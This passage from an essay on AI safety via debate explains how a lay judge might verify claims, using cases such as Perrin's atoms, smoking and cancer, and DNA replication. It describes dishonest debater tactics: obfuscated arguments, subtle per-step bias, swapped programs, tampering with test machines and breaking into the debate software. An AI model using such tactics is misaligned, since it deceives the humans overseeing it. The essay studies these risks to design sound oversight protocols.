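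Alice can still cheat a little at every step. Suppose the question is whether heads will outnumber tails in 10,000 tosses, and she gives each toss a 51% chance of heads instead of 50%. The judge would need a very large sample to notice the difference at any one toss, but the chance of a majority of heads rises from about 50% to about 98%.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the final answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the steps. They measure this sensitivity with a number K, which limits how far the final probability can move when every step's probability moves by a given amount. The number of samples the judge needs grows with K² but doesn't otherwise depend on the length of the calculation. For a majority vote, K grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so the judge's samples grow in proportion to the tosses and the protocol doesn't reduce the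 judge's work. The protocol is useful when the errors mostly cancel out or only a few steps matter.

Even in the best cases the guarantee is far from practical, because the number of samples the judge needs can be impossibly large even though it doesn't grow. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million samples to settle one objection, and if the step is a human judgement, each sample is a person's opinion. Researchers rarely try to make the constants small in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer.

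Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice works through the published studies and excludes one, stating a 3/4 probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the protocol sends the study to human raters, and Alice wins if the fraction who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4. This tests whether Alice predicted the raters correctly, not whether the study is flawed. If most raters share a misconception about statistics, the honest answer in this protocol is to predict the judgments that follow from that misconception.

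Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to the problem in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one debater breaks the question into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their guarantee again requires assuming that small errors don't add up to a different answer. In a 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether a judge could read less by choosing at random where to look. They found that this saves almost nothing, because for questions that depend on the whole input the judge still has to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

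### Running code

In practice a judge can often skip the bisection and have a computer run the whole program. The conference slides for the 2023 work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include an invented debate that ends this way. One debater claims it can reverse the one-way function that protects Bitcoin, and backs this up with impressive-sounding nonsense about quantum primes. The opponent calls it a lie, but the judge can't tell which of them understands the mathematics. The opponent then supplies a file of test inputs and predicts that the first debater's program will either fail on at least one of them or take more than an hour. The first debater hands over code that doesn't work, and the opponent wins.

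The judge in this story learns nothing about cryptography and doesn't need to. The result is trustworthy because the opponent said what would count as failure before anybody ran the program, and because neither debater reported the result. To guarantee both, a real protocol would have to fix the code, the inputs and the pass mark in advance, run everything on a machine that neither debater controls, and show the judge the log. A debater with access to the machine could tamper with the test.

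Running an opponent's code is also risky, and in the slides the debate continues only after a statement that the code is safe. Irving and colleagues warned that a capable enough debater might break into the software that runs the debate and change the rules so that both sides always win. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt while the rules are still intact, but would have no reason to report it once the attempt has succeeded.

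The judges in Elasky and colleagues' programming debates could check a critic's objection only by reasoning through the program themselves, so a logged run of the program would also have helped them.

Still, a program that passes every test may fail on an input nobody tried. This matters less for the Bitcoin claim, which a single failure refutes, than for a claim that something always holds. A dishonest debater defending a general claim would offer many successful runs and hope the opponent can't find the exception.

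### Machine-checked proof

A proof covers all the cases at once, but somebody has to check it. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one small inference, which the judge may be able to check without knowing what the words mean. For example, if all forgetful functors are unique and X is a forgetful functor, then X is unique. Alice can't keep moving to a new objection, because she committed herself to the location of the first mistake.

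Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could get a hidden flaw past such a judge. A proof assistant removes that worry by having a computer do the checking. In Lean, the proof assistant that many mathematicians now use, an author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Whether a step sounds right makes no difference to the kernel, so belief bias can't affect the check. An author can still leave a gap with a placeholder or add an unproved axiom. But Lean can list what a proof relies on, and the protocol can reject any proof that relies on more than the standard axioms.

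Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their own theorem about random steps, mainly because they wanted to learn the language. A formal proof certifies only the statement that the computer checked, and theirs differs slightly from the one in the paper. The checked protocol has some different details, including the source of the random numbers and the constants. The difference is harmless in this case, and the researchers point it out and tell readers to trust the checked constants if in doubt.

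Any mathematical paper can have the same gap. If the paper includes a complete Lean proof, a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the title. Without one, the reader also has to check the reasoning, which may take specialists months.

A debate judge faces the same division. With a Lean proof, the debaters can argue only about the statement, which is usually a few lines long, and the definitions it uses. Without one, they still have to find a faulty step, and the judge may be unable to recognise it when they do.

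Formal statements can mislead in ways a layperson wouldn't notice. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and include no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The claim that subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives back the original number is therefore false for zero. A dishonest debater could also prove a theorem under assumptions that nothing satisfies. Lean would accept the proof, since anything follows from a contradiction, and the judge would see a theorem with an impressive title marked as verified.

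### Whether the program fits the question

A dishonest debater could use an even simpler trick in the hot hand dispute. Instead of averaging the shares in the table of coin tosses, the debater could count all the tosses that follow a head together. Four of these eight tosses are heads, which gives exactly 1/2. The debater could submit a program that does this for a million sequences, let a trusted machine run it and show the judge a genuine log reading 0.50. But the question about the 1985 study concerns the average of the shares, which the program doesn't calculate.

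The honest debater can rightly reply that Gilovich and colleagues averaged over players, and the judge can confirm this from a quotation of the original paper. But the honest debater has to notice the switch and explain it briefly, and a layperson could easily see two programs that differ in one line and give different answers as a draw.

A program could not answer some other questions about the hot hand. The 1985 study also tested whether a hit made the next shot more likely to go in. The bias is small in that comparison, and the study found no effect there either. Miller and Sanjurjo reply that a single hit is a weak sign that a player is hot, so such a test would probably miss a real effect. A simulation can support this claim only by assuming a particular model of how hot players behave.

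Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the bias but think the data are too limited to replace the old conclusion with a new one. Miller and Sanjurjo found five players who were significantly streaky when tested one at a time. Ritzwoller and Romano corrected for the number of players tested, since with 26 players some are likely to look streaky by chance. They found consistent evidence of streakiness in only one, Shooter 109, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. They also calculated that the experiments were too small to detect streakiness of a realistic size. Both pairs of researchers can be right about their own test, because there can be enough evidence to show that the group as a whole is streaky but not enough to identify which players are.

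People also disagree about whether shooting alone in a gym tells us about real games. Miller and Sanjurjo distrust game data because a hot player may attempt harder shots and attract more defenders, which would hide the effect. Molyneux (2017), writing on Gelman's blog, thought it was a mistake to dismiss game data, because shot choice and defence would have to cancel out the hot hand "with astonishing consistency". Gelman accepted Miller and Sanjurjo's correction but, in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), still thought the original study had shown that fans greatly overestimate the effect. Two debaters asked "Is the hot hand real?" could agree about every calculation and still disagree about the answer.

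Because a program may not fit the question, there is a limit to how far a judge should trust even a perfect log. Suppose a logged program run supports the earlier claim that had one chance in twenty of being true. If the run gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred, the likelihood ratio is 99 and the chance that the claim is true rises to about 84%. If there is also one chance in ten that the program doesn't fit the question, and a dishonest debater would choose such a program only if it gave the answer they wanted, the likelihood ratio falls to about 9 and the chance that the claim is true falls to about 32%. Eliminating the computing errors would raise it only to 34%.

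Most of the remaining doubt is therefore about the choice of program, and a protocol should let the debaters contest it. For example, each debater could submit its own program before seeing any output. If the results differ, the debaters bisect the programs to find the first line where they disagree, such as whether to average over players or over shots. The judge then only has to decide which of the two lines matches the question. A quotation is enough to settle a line about the 1985 study, but a line about how a hot player behaves in a real game needs evidence from outside the program.

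## Many independent lines of evidence

Evidence from outside a program usually comes in pieces, and few are strong enough to decide a question alone. But the likelihood ratios of independent pieces multiply, so five independent studies with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 2^5, or 32. That would bring the one-in-twenty claim past even odds, since it needed only 19 to reach them. Two long disputes ended mainly because evidence accumulated in this way, and in both, much depended on whether the pieces were independent.

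### Counting molecules

Chemists had used atoms in their calculations since John Dalton's work in the early 1800s. Around 1900, some prominent scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach, still thought of atoms as a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or in the corresponding weight of any other substance.

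One of Perrin's methods compared tiny grains suspended in water with the atmosphere. Air thins with height, and an atmosphere of pure oxygen would thin by half about every 5 kilometres. Perrin reasoned that if water consists of moving molecules, they should jostle the grains and hold them up in the same way, but the grains would thin out much faster because they are heavier. He prepared resin grains less than half a thousandth of a millimetre across and counted some 13,000 of them under a microscope at four heights, 30 thousandths of a millimetre apart. The counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, so the grains thinned by about half at each step. The halving height for oxygen is roughly 170 million times greater, so an oxygen molecule must be roughly 170 million times lighter than a grain weighed in water. Perrin knew what his grains weighed, so he could calculate the weight of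 an oxygen molecule and the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen.

Perrin began this work in 1908. By 1913, in his book *Les Atomes*, he could list thirteen determinations:

| Phenomenon | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Movements of small grains in a liquid, four methods | 6.5 to 6.9 |
| Scattering of light, two methods | 6.0 and 7.5 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
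| Electric charge on microscopic spheres | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity, four methods | 6.0 to 7.1 |

The modern value of Avogadro's number is 6.02 × 10²³. If molecules did not exist, there would be no reason for calculations based on the colour of the sky and on the helium given off by radium to produce the same number. Suppose each calculation could then have landed anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning ten powers of ten. The band from 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³ takes up about a hundredth of that scale, so each agreement would be about 100 times as probable if molecules were real.

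However, the thirteen results are not all independent. The four that used grains came from Perrin's own laboratory, and each calculation needed the size of the grains. All four are 8% to 15% too high, and an error in that size could have pushed them in the same direction. It is safer to count each row of the table once, which leaves five agreements with the first row and a combined ratio of 100^5, or ten billion. The true ratio must be lower, since physicists already had a rough idea of the answer and may have distrusted results far from it, but even a much lower ratio would be strong evidence.

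In November 1908, Ostwald signed the preface to a new edition of his chemistry textbook, in which he announced that he accepted atoms. Mach remained doubtful for years. The dispute had lasted a century, but the decisive part began in 1905, when Albert Einstein worked out how the jostling of visible grains depends on the number of molecules, and took less than ten years.

### Smoking and lung cancer

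In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. Other researchers then followed healthy people for years and found that cigarette smokers died of the disease about ten times as often as nonsmokers. Asking people about their habits before they fell ill removed the worry that patients had misremembered.

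The surveys did not answer the objection of Ronald Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time, who smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco industry. He suggested that some people inherit both a liking for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. Such a gene would produce the same association in every survey, so another hundred surveys would not help to rule it out. The surveys were independent evidence against errors such as bad memory or an unrepresentative hospital, but they counted as only one piece of evidence on Fisher's gene because it would affect them all in the same way.

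Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered him in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), a review that included a short piece of algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden cause produces the association. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers have the hidden cause. People with it get lung cancer at rate b, and people without it at a lower rate a. The relative risk, the smokers' rate divided by the nonsmokers' rate, is then

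R = [p₁b + (1 − p₁)a] / [p₀b + (1 − p₀)a].

If nobody gets the disease without the hidden cause, a is zero and R equals p₁/p₀. If a is greater than zero, both groups have extra cases and R moves closer to 1, so R cannot exceed p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold risk, the hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

To explain a ninefold risk among smokers, a hidden cause must usually be much more than nine times as common among them as among nonsmokers. Suppose a gene multiplies the risk by 20 and 5% of nonsmokers carry it. If 45% of smokers carried it, nine times the share among nonsmokers, their risk would be only 4.9 times as high. A ninefold risk would require 87% of smokers to carry it. If more than one nonsmoker in nine has the hidden cause, it can't explain a ninefold risk at all, because it would be less than nine times as common among smokers even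 if all of them had it.

The inequality doesn't rule out such a gene, but it meant that a sceptic who said something else might explain the link had to argue for a very strong factor that nobody had noticed. Cornfield and colleagues also cited evidence that a human gene could not easily explain, such as the tumours that tobacco tar caused on the skin of mice.

An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, fourteen years after the 1950 studies. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman looked for signs in citations that a dispute had ended. While scientists disagree, their papers tend to form separate clusters that cite one another, and as they come to agree, the divisions between clusters matter less to the network as a whole. Shwed and Bearman found this pattern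 in cases that scientists now regard as closed, including the harm of smoking and the finding that coffee does not cause cancer. They also found that researchers in some disputes answer a question and move on to harder ones, while in others they keep returning to the same question for years. Their measure can be used to date the end of a dispute, but not to determine whether scientists got the answer right.

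### Ten items or one

Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. Ten reports that all repeat one such piece have a combined ratio of 2. The independent evidence raises the probability of the one-in-twenty claim to 98%, while the repeated reports raise it to under 10%.

A judge who sees ten reports that agree rarely knows which case applies, and even a small suspicion does a lot of damage. Suppose each item supports the claim with probability 2/3 if it is true and 1/3 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 2. Ten independent items will all agree with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%, even if the claim is true. Ten copies always agree. Complete agreement is therefore itself a sign of copying:

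| Chance beforehand that all ten share one source | Likelihood ratio when all ten agree | Chance that the one-in-twenty claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 73% |
| 1% | 7.1 | 27% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 11% |
| Certain | 2 | 10% |

A judge of AI debates has good reason for that suspicion. Developers may use the same trained model for both sides, as Irving and colleagues proposed to keep them evenly matched. Even two different models will have learned from much the same text. If an error appears in that text thousands of times, both debaters may believe it, and then the honest one won't challenge it.

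Some debate rules make this worse. When a team at OpenAI tested debate with human players in 2019, they told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. *Writeup*, an account of that work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains that the judge may then treat as true any claim both debaters accept. This saves time, and it works if an honest debater knows the facts. But if both debaters have learned the same mistake, their agreement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

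The papers that debaters cite can also share a single source. Ten reviews may summarise one trial, just as several European bans on cyclamate followed one American decision. A debate protocol can help by requiring debaters to name the data behind each piece of evidence and letting their opponents quote passages showing that two papers used the same data. A judge can check such a quotation without understanding the field.

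### One line of argument

More basically, accumulated evidence suits debate poorly because a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments. In Irving and colleagues' game, a debater even loses for switching from one argument to another. One path is enough to refute a chain of reasoning, because one bad step makes the whole chain fail. But Perrin's case was strong because many different lines of evidence led to the same result, and the judge would see only one of them.

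Debaters also choose which evidence to show. Suppose researchers have tested a false claim in 100 studies, and each study has a 5% chance of supporting it by accident. About five will support it, and the dishonest debater can quote all five accurately. If the claim were true and half the studies had detected the effect, a debater with room for five quotations would also show five. The judge sees five supporting studies either way, so the quotations have a likelihood ratio near 1. The judge could distinguish the two cases by learning how many of the 100 studies supported the claim, 5 or 50.

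An opponent will attack the weakest line of evidence. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the other side's arguments, even if it gave several, which lets a short debate stand in for a long one. In Doll and Hill's first study, lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say that they inhaled, the opposite of what one would expect if smoke causes the disease. Fisher emphasized this result. If one flaw decided the debate, he might have won on that point, though it hardly affected the rest of the evidence.

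Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2018 and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They also proposed that one debater commit to a summary of all the evidence and the other challenge any part of it, until the debate narrows to one consideration. Together, these suggestions amount to a ledger in which one debater lists ten studies, weights each one and adds up the weights, and the opponent picks the entry that looks most inflated for the judge to examine.

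Irving and colleagues said this works perfectly when a simple operation such as addition combines the entries, but were unsure about other cases. Likelihood ratios can be combined by adding their logarithms, but only if the items are independent. When studies overlap, the total can be wrong even if every entry is right. The rules could let an opponent challenge a group of entries for sharing a source, but ten entries form 1,013 groups of two or more. The rules must also let an opponent challenge omissions, since a missing study has no entry to challenge.

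Small exaggerations are hard to catch too. If a debater gives each of ten studies a ratio of 2.5 when 2 would be fair, no single ratio will look outrageous to a judge, but the combined ratio rises from 1,024 to more than 9,500.

To dispute an average over a million measurements, the debaters have to keep halving the data until one measurement is left. Irving and colleagues pointed out that the judge must be able to understand how the debaters define each half, and that the debaters must be able to calculate the average within it. Barnes and colleagues found a way to cheat when the opponent can only estimate counts for large groups. Suppose a debater overstates a count by 1,000 in a million entries and spreads the excess evenly. Neither half ever looks clearly wrong, so the opponent has to guess which one to pursue. After 20 halvings, the remaining entry has about a one in a thousand chance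 of being false.

### Obfuscated arguments

That trick is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters may know that something is wrong but neither can find the error. Elizabeth Barnes came across one while playing both sides of a practice debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that the distances must be equal without friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she couldn't say where that argument went wrong.

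*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) showed that a dishonest debater can easily split a false claim into parts so that the honest debater can't tell which part is false. Its example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge and nobody has managed to factor. The honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and divides this into two claims: no prime factor is smaller than X, and none is larger than X. By choosing X well, the dishonest debater can make the two claims look equally doubtful. At least one must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody knows how to compute.

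The general recipe needs no cryptography. To defend a false claim F, choose some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that nobody present can settle. Then assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion X by choosing a new uncertain statement B and replacing X with two assertions, "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X is true." Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when X is true, both new assertions are true, and when X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds the argument rests on 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and the honest debater can do no better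 than guess which one.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. They were less hopeful about ordinary questions, because for every physics puzzle they were studying, they could build dishonest arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps, and a critic can always say that one of the steps must be wrong. If a critic loses unless it finds the flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but without that rule anybody can veto any long argument.

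Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short relative to the debaters' resources or robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Perrin's case was robust, since a critic who refuted one determination would still have had to explain the others. So a better protocol may be able to check long arguments built on accumulated evidence, even though a single line of argument represents such evidence badly.

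### Prover-estimator debate

Two recent protocols build on this idea. They use different roles for the two debaters, and neither role requires a critic to know where the flaw is. In the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose, Alice is the prover, who breaks the question down, and Bob is the estimator, who only states probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

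1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims. A fixed rule determines what the answer is for each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every such combination.
4. A trusted random generator draws one combination using Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into an answer. If this differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains points from him. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
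5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes his new figure, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, the judge decides it, and Bob's last figure is scored against the verdict in the same way.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Since Bob can keep his estimates close to the truth, this rewards her on average for answering correctly.

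An obfuscated argument might have four subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows the conclusion is false but not which subclaim is, so he says that exactly one is false, with a 25% chance for each. Every combination the generator draws then contains one false subclaim, so the result agrees with Bob's earlier figure and Alice gains nothing. She has to pick a subclaim, which Bob considers 75% likely to be true. Three times in four it is true and his figure was 25 points too low; otherwise his figure was 75 points too high. These errors cancel out on average, so Alice can't expect to gain unless she knows where the flaw is, in which case it is no longer hidden from both sides.

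Bob must give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because the subclaims may depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that an honest debater who rates each of two claims at 50% leaves out that only one of them can be true. The same applies to evidence. If ten studies are each 80% likely to be sound and their errors are independent, the probability that at least six are sound is 97%. If they all rest on one data set, that probability is 80%. An estimator who knows about the shared data can include it in the probabilities without having to persuade the judge of it in words.

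### Stability

In this protocol, Bob can attack a correct argument from an honest Alice by slightly lowering the probability he gives each step. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, Bob can claim that one is wrong, with a 1% chance for each. His probability for each step is then off by only one percentage point, but he has rejected a true conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that honesty wins to stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever the probability of each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, the chance of getting the wrong answer is at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more robust argument.

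Suppose 66 of 99 studies of a drug show that it works. To overturn the claim that most of the studies show this, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. That is about a quarter of them, so ρ is about 4. For the argument that needs all 100 steps, ρ is 100, because one wrong step is enough to overturn it.

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting how far the overall probability of each subclaim may move. Only an honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. If her argument is wrong, Bob can avoid losing to her on average even when it is unstable, so the protocol rejects some true claims rather than accepting false ones.

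The proof has practical limits. Bob's computing effort is proportional to Alice's, but the proven bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can't just present ten studies side by side. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. It shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find one. The guarantee is for the average over many questions, which may be enough to train honest debaters but doesn't make the verdict on a particular question reliable.

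### Checking one piece at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol, and its guarantee covers each individual question. Bob no longer estimates anything:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says whether each is true. Under the fixed rule, her statements must lead to her answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the result exceeds a set limit, Alice loses.
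3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, more often choosing those that matter more. Alice must defend what she said about it, and the process repeats.
4. At the last level the judge checks a single claim. Alice wins if she was right about it.

The sensitivity in step 2 equals ρ, and mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that claims most of the sound papers in a field support its method. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers do and her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob catches a false statement about one time in four by picking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 of 99 do, one error would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The sensitivity is then 50, and she loses if the limit is 4, even if every paper is sound.

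An honest Alice always wins this game if her argument is stable enough and the judge makes no mistakes. A dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one time in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch her with 95% probability. Checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only question the judge and has no access to how the judge reaches an answer.

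But real judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong. Over 190 repetitions, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least once, so a single loss would no longer show that she lied. Developers would have to compare how often she loses with how often the judge errs, which takes many more repetitions.

The fixed rule matters just as much. The rule "most sound papers support it" would have given the wrong answer about continental drift in the 1930s, even if the debaters were honest. It also counts papers separately even if they share a weakness that no one can see in a single paper. Fisher argued that the smoking surveys had this problem, and a judge who checked one of them at random would have found nothing wrong with it.

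Alice could be required to add one more subclaim, that no common source or hidden cause explains all 99 papers. The conclusion would then depend on it completely, but the sensitivity would rise only from about 4 to about 5, because the other subclaims are unaffected. Bob would pick this subclaim about one time in five. For smoking, Cornfield's inequality lets a layperson check it. If Bob names a suspected cause, the judge needs only two survey figures, how common it is among smokers and how common it is among everyone else.

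## Decisive experiments

Nobody could run the experiment that would have answered Fisher directly, which meant randomly assigning people to smoke or not smoke for decades and counting the cancers in each group. Random assignment would have spread the gene that Fisher suggested might cause both smoking and cancer evenly between the groups, so it could not have explained a difference in cancer rates. When scientists can run such an experiment, a single result can outweigh many surveys, because explanations that fit the surveys equally well predict different results in the experiment.

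### Three ways to copy a molecule

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA, the molecule that carries genes, consists of two long chains wound around each other, and that the sequence of chemical units along one chain determines the sequence along the other. This suggested that a cell could copy DNA by separating the chains and building a new partner for each, so that every copy would contain one old chain and one new one. Biologists call this semi-conservative copying.

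The biologist Max Delbrück did not believe the chains could separate. The philosopher Marcel Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, quotes a letter of May 1953 in which Delbrück told Watson that the difficulty of untangling them seemed "insuperable". Bacteria copy their DNA so fast that the molecule would have to spin at enormous speed to untangle. It does spin that fast, with the help of enzymes that cut and rejoin the chains. In 1954 Delbrück instead suggested dispersive copying, in which pieces of the old molecule end up scattered through both copies. Gunther Stent suggested conservative copying, in which the cell copies the double chain as a whole and the original survives intact beside an entirely new molecule.

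The three proposals differ in where the old atoms go, and Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl found a way to follow them. Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, describe the procedure:

1. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on food containing nitrogen-15, a heavier form of nitrogen, so that the bacteria built heavy DNA.
2. They added ten times as much ordinary nitrogen, so that nearly all the DNA made from then on was light.
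3. They took samples as the bacteria multiplied. Each generation lasted about 50 minutes.
4. They broke the cells open and spun the contents in a salt solution for 20 hours at almost 45,000 revolutions a minute. The solution became denser towards the outside, and the DNA collected in a band where the solution matched its own density.

Anyone who can halve a number can work out what each proposal predicts:

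| Type of copying | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative | All half-heavy | Half of it half-heavy, half of it light |
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | A quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive | All half-heavy | All about a quarter heavy |

After one generation, Meselson and Stahl found only half-heavy DNA. This counted against conservative copying, which would have left the original heavy molecules in place, but fitted the other two proposals equally well. After two generations, they found equal amounts of half-heavy and light DNA. If the cell scattered the old material more thinly with each copying, the half-heavy band would have moved towards the light one, but it stayed where it was.

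To test Delbrück's scheme, Meselson and Stahl also heated the half-heavy DNA to 100 °C for half an hour. It separated into a heavy kind and a light kind, each with about half the original molecular weight. Chains patched together from old and new pieces would not have separated this way.

After Meselson and Stahl's experiment, almost everyone accepted that cells copy DNA semi-conservatively. The only exception Marcel Weber knows of is Delbrück, who had sent their paper to the journal. Growing two generations of bacteria and running the centrifuge once takes less than a day. But the result came four years after Watson and Crick proposed this way of copying, and it depended on a method of separating DNA by density that Meselson, Stahl and a colleague had published only in 1957.

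### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment can prove a theory by eliminating its rivals, mainly because a hypothesis alone predicts nothing. Conservative copying predicts a heavy band only if, among other things, each band consists of single DNA molecules. Philosophers call such background beliefs auxiliary assumptions. If a hypothesis H and an assumption A together imply a result, and the result doesn't occur, it follows only that H and A are not both true. The experiment shows that there is an error, but in Duhem's words, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us."

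Meselson and Stahl knew they had such a gap. Suppose a cell copied its DNA conservatively and the heavy original then stuck end to end to the light copy. The pair would be half-heavy, and if heating broke the join, it would also separate into a heavy piece and a light one. They therefore claimed only that DNA has two "subunits" that survive copying, and stated that they hadn't shown these to be Watson and Crick's chains. They had another reason for caution, because salmon sperm DNA kept its full molecular weight when they heated it. Either its subunits were more tightly bound than those of bacterial DNA, or bacterial DNA had a more complex structure.

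In private, Meselson was less guarded and sent Watson a comic verse celebrating the result as a triumph for Watson and Crick, "or else a diabolical camouflage". About five years later, his student Ron Rolfe removed most of the remaining doubt by breaking the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves. If the DNA had been heavy and light molecules joined end to end, most fragments would have been heavy or light, but the density stayed the same. Meselson and Stahl had also misjudged the length of their molecules, because the needle they used to load the samples had cut the DNA into pieces. Luckily, this didn't matter because the method sorts molecules by density, not length.

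Duhem's second objection was that scientists may not have thought of the right hypothesis. His example was light. In 1850 Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory predicted and the particle theory did not. Physicists later concluded that light behaves as both a wave and a particle. According to *Crucial Experiments Vindicated*, which reexamines this case, scientists can describe such a result without assuming either theory is true, so the result survives when theories change. The paper also distinguishes crucial experiments, which support one theory against its rivals, from decisive ones. A judge who chooses between two answers could easily miss this distinction and take proof that one answer is wrong as proof that the other is right.

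Marcel Weber replies that Duhem proved only that experiment and deductive logic can't single out a hypothesis with certainty. Scientists also reason from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. Semi-conservative copying, together with what Meselson and Stahl knew about their centrifuge, explains the bands without further assumptions. Conservative copying explains them only if old molecules always stick to new ones, and nothing in the hypothesis explains why they should. So scientists could accept semi-conservative copying together with the claim that each band consists of single molecules, before anyone had tested that claim.

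He concedes that other hypotheses were conceivable besides the three. For example, a cell might make two new molecules and destroy the original. But by the mid-1950s biologists knew enough about DNA to rule out most alternatives, since any mechanism had to reproduce the exact sequence of units.

This is a good account of how experts reason, but a poor rule for a lay judge. Debaters trained to win will be good at making an explanation sound complete, and the judge may not know enough to notice an extra assumption. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) offers more useful help. It argues that people solve the problem in practice by adding information about the system under test, which tells them where to put the blame. For Meselson and Stahl, this included a mixture of known heavy and light DNA, which formed two separate bands as expected.

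An experiment is weaker evidence when the losing side has a plausible excuse. Suppose one hypothesis almost certainly predicts the result, and its rival can produce the same result only if an auxiliary assumption fails in the right way, which has probability q. The likelihood ratio is then about 1/q. If the first hypothesis had a 5% chance of being true before the experiment, the result raises that to 72% when q is 2%, but only to 21% when q is 20%. A dishonest debater who has lost an experiment will therefore try to persuade the judge that q was large. This argument is less attractive before the experiment, because doubts about the apparatus would also weaken a result in the debater's favour.

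### Parity

For three decades, physicists believed that the mirror image of any possible physical process was also possible. They called this the conservation of parity. In the 1950s they found two particles with the same mass and lifetime, but one decayed into two smaller particles and the other into three. If parity was conserved, a single kind of particle could not do both.

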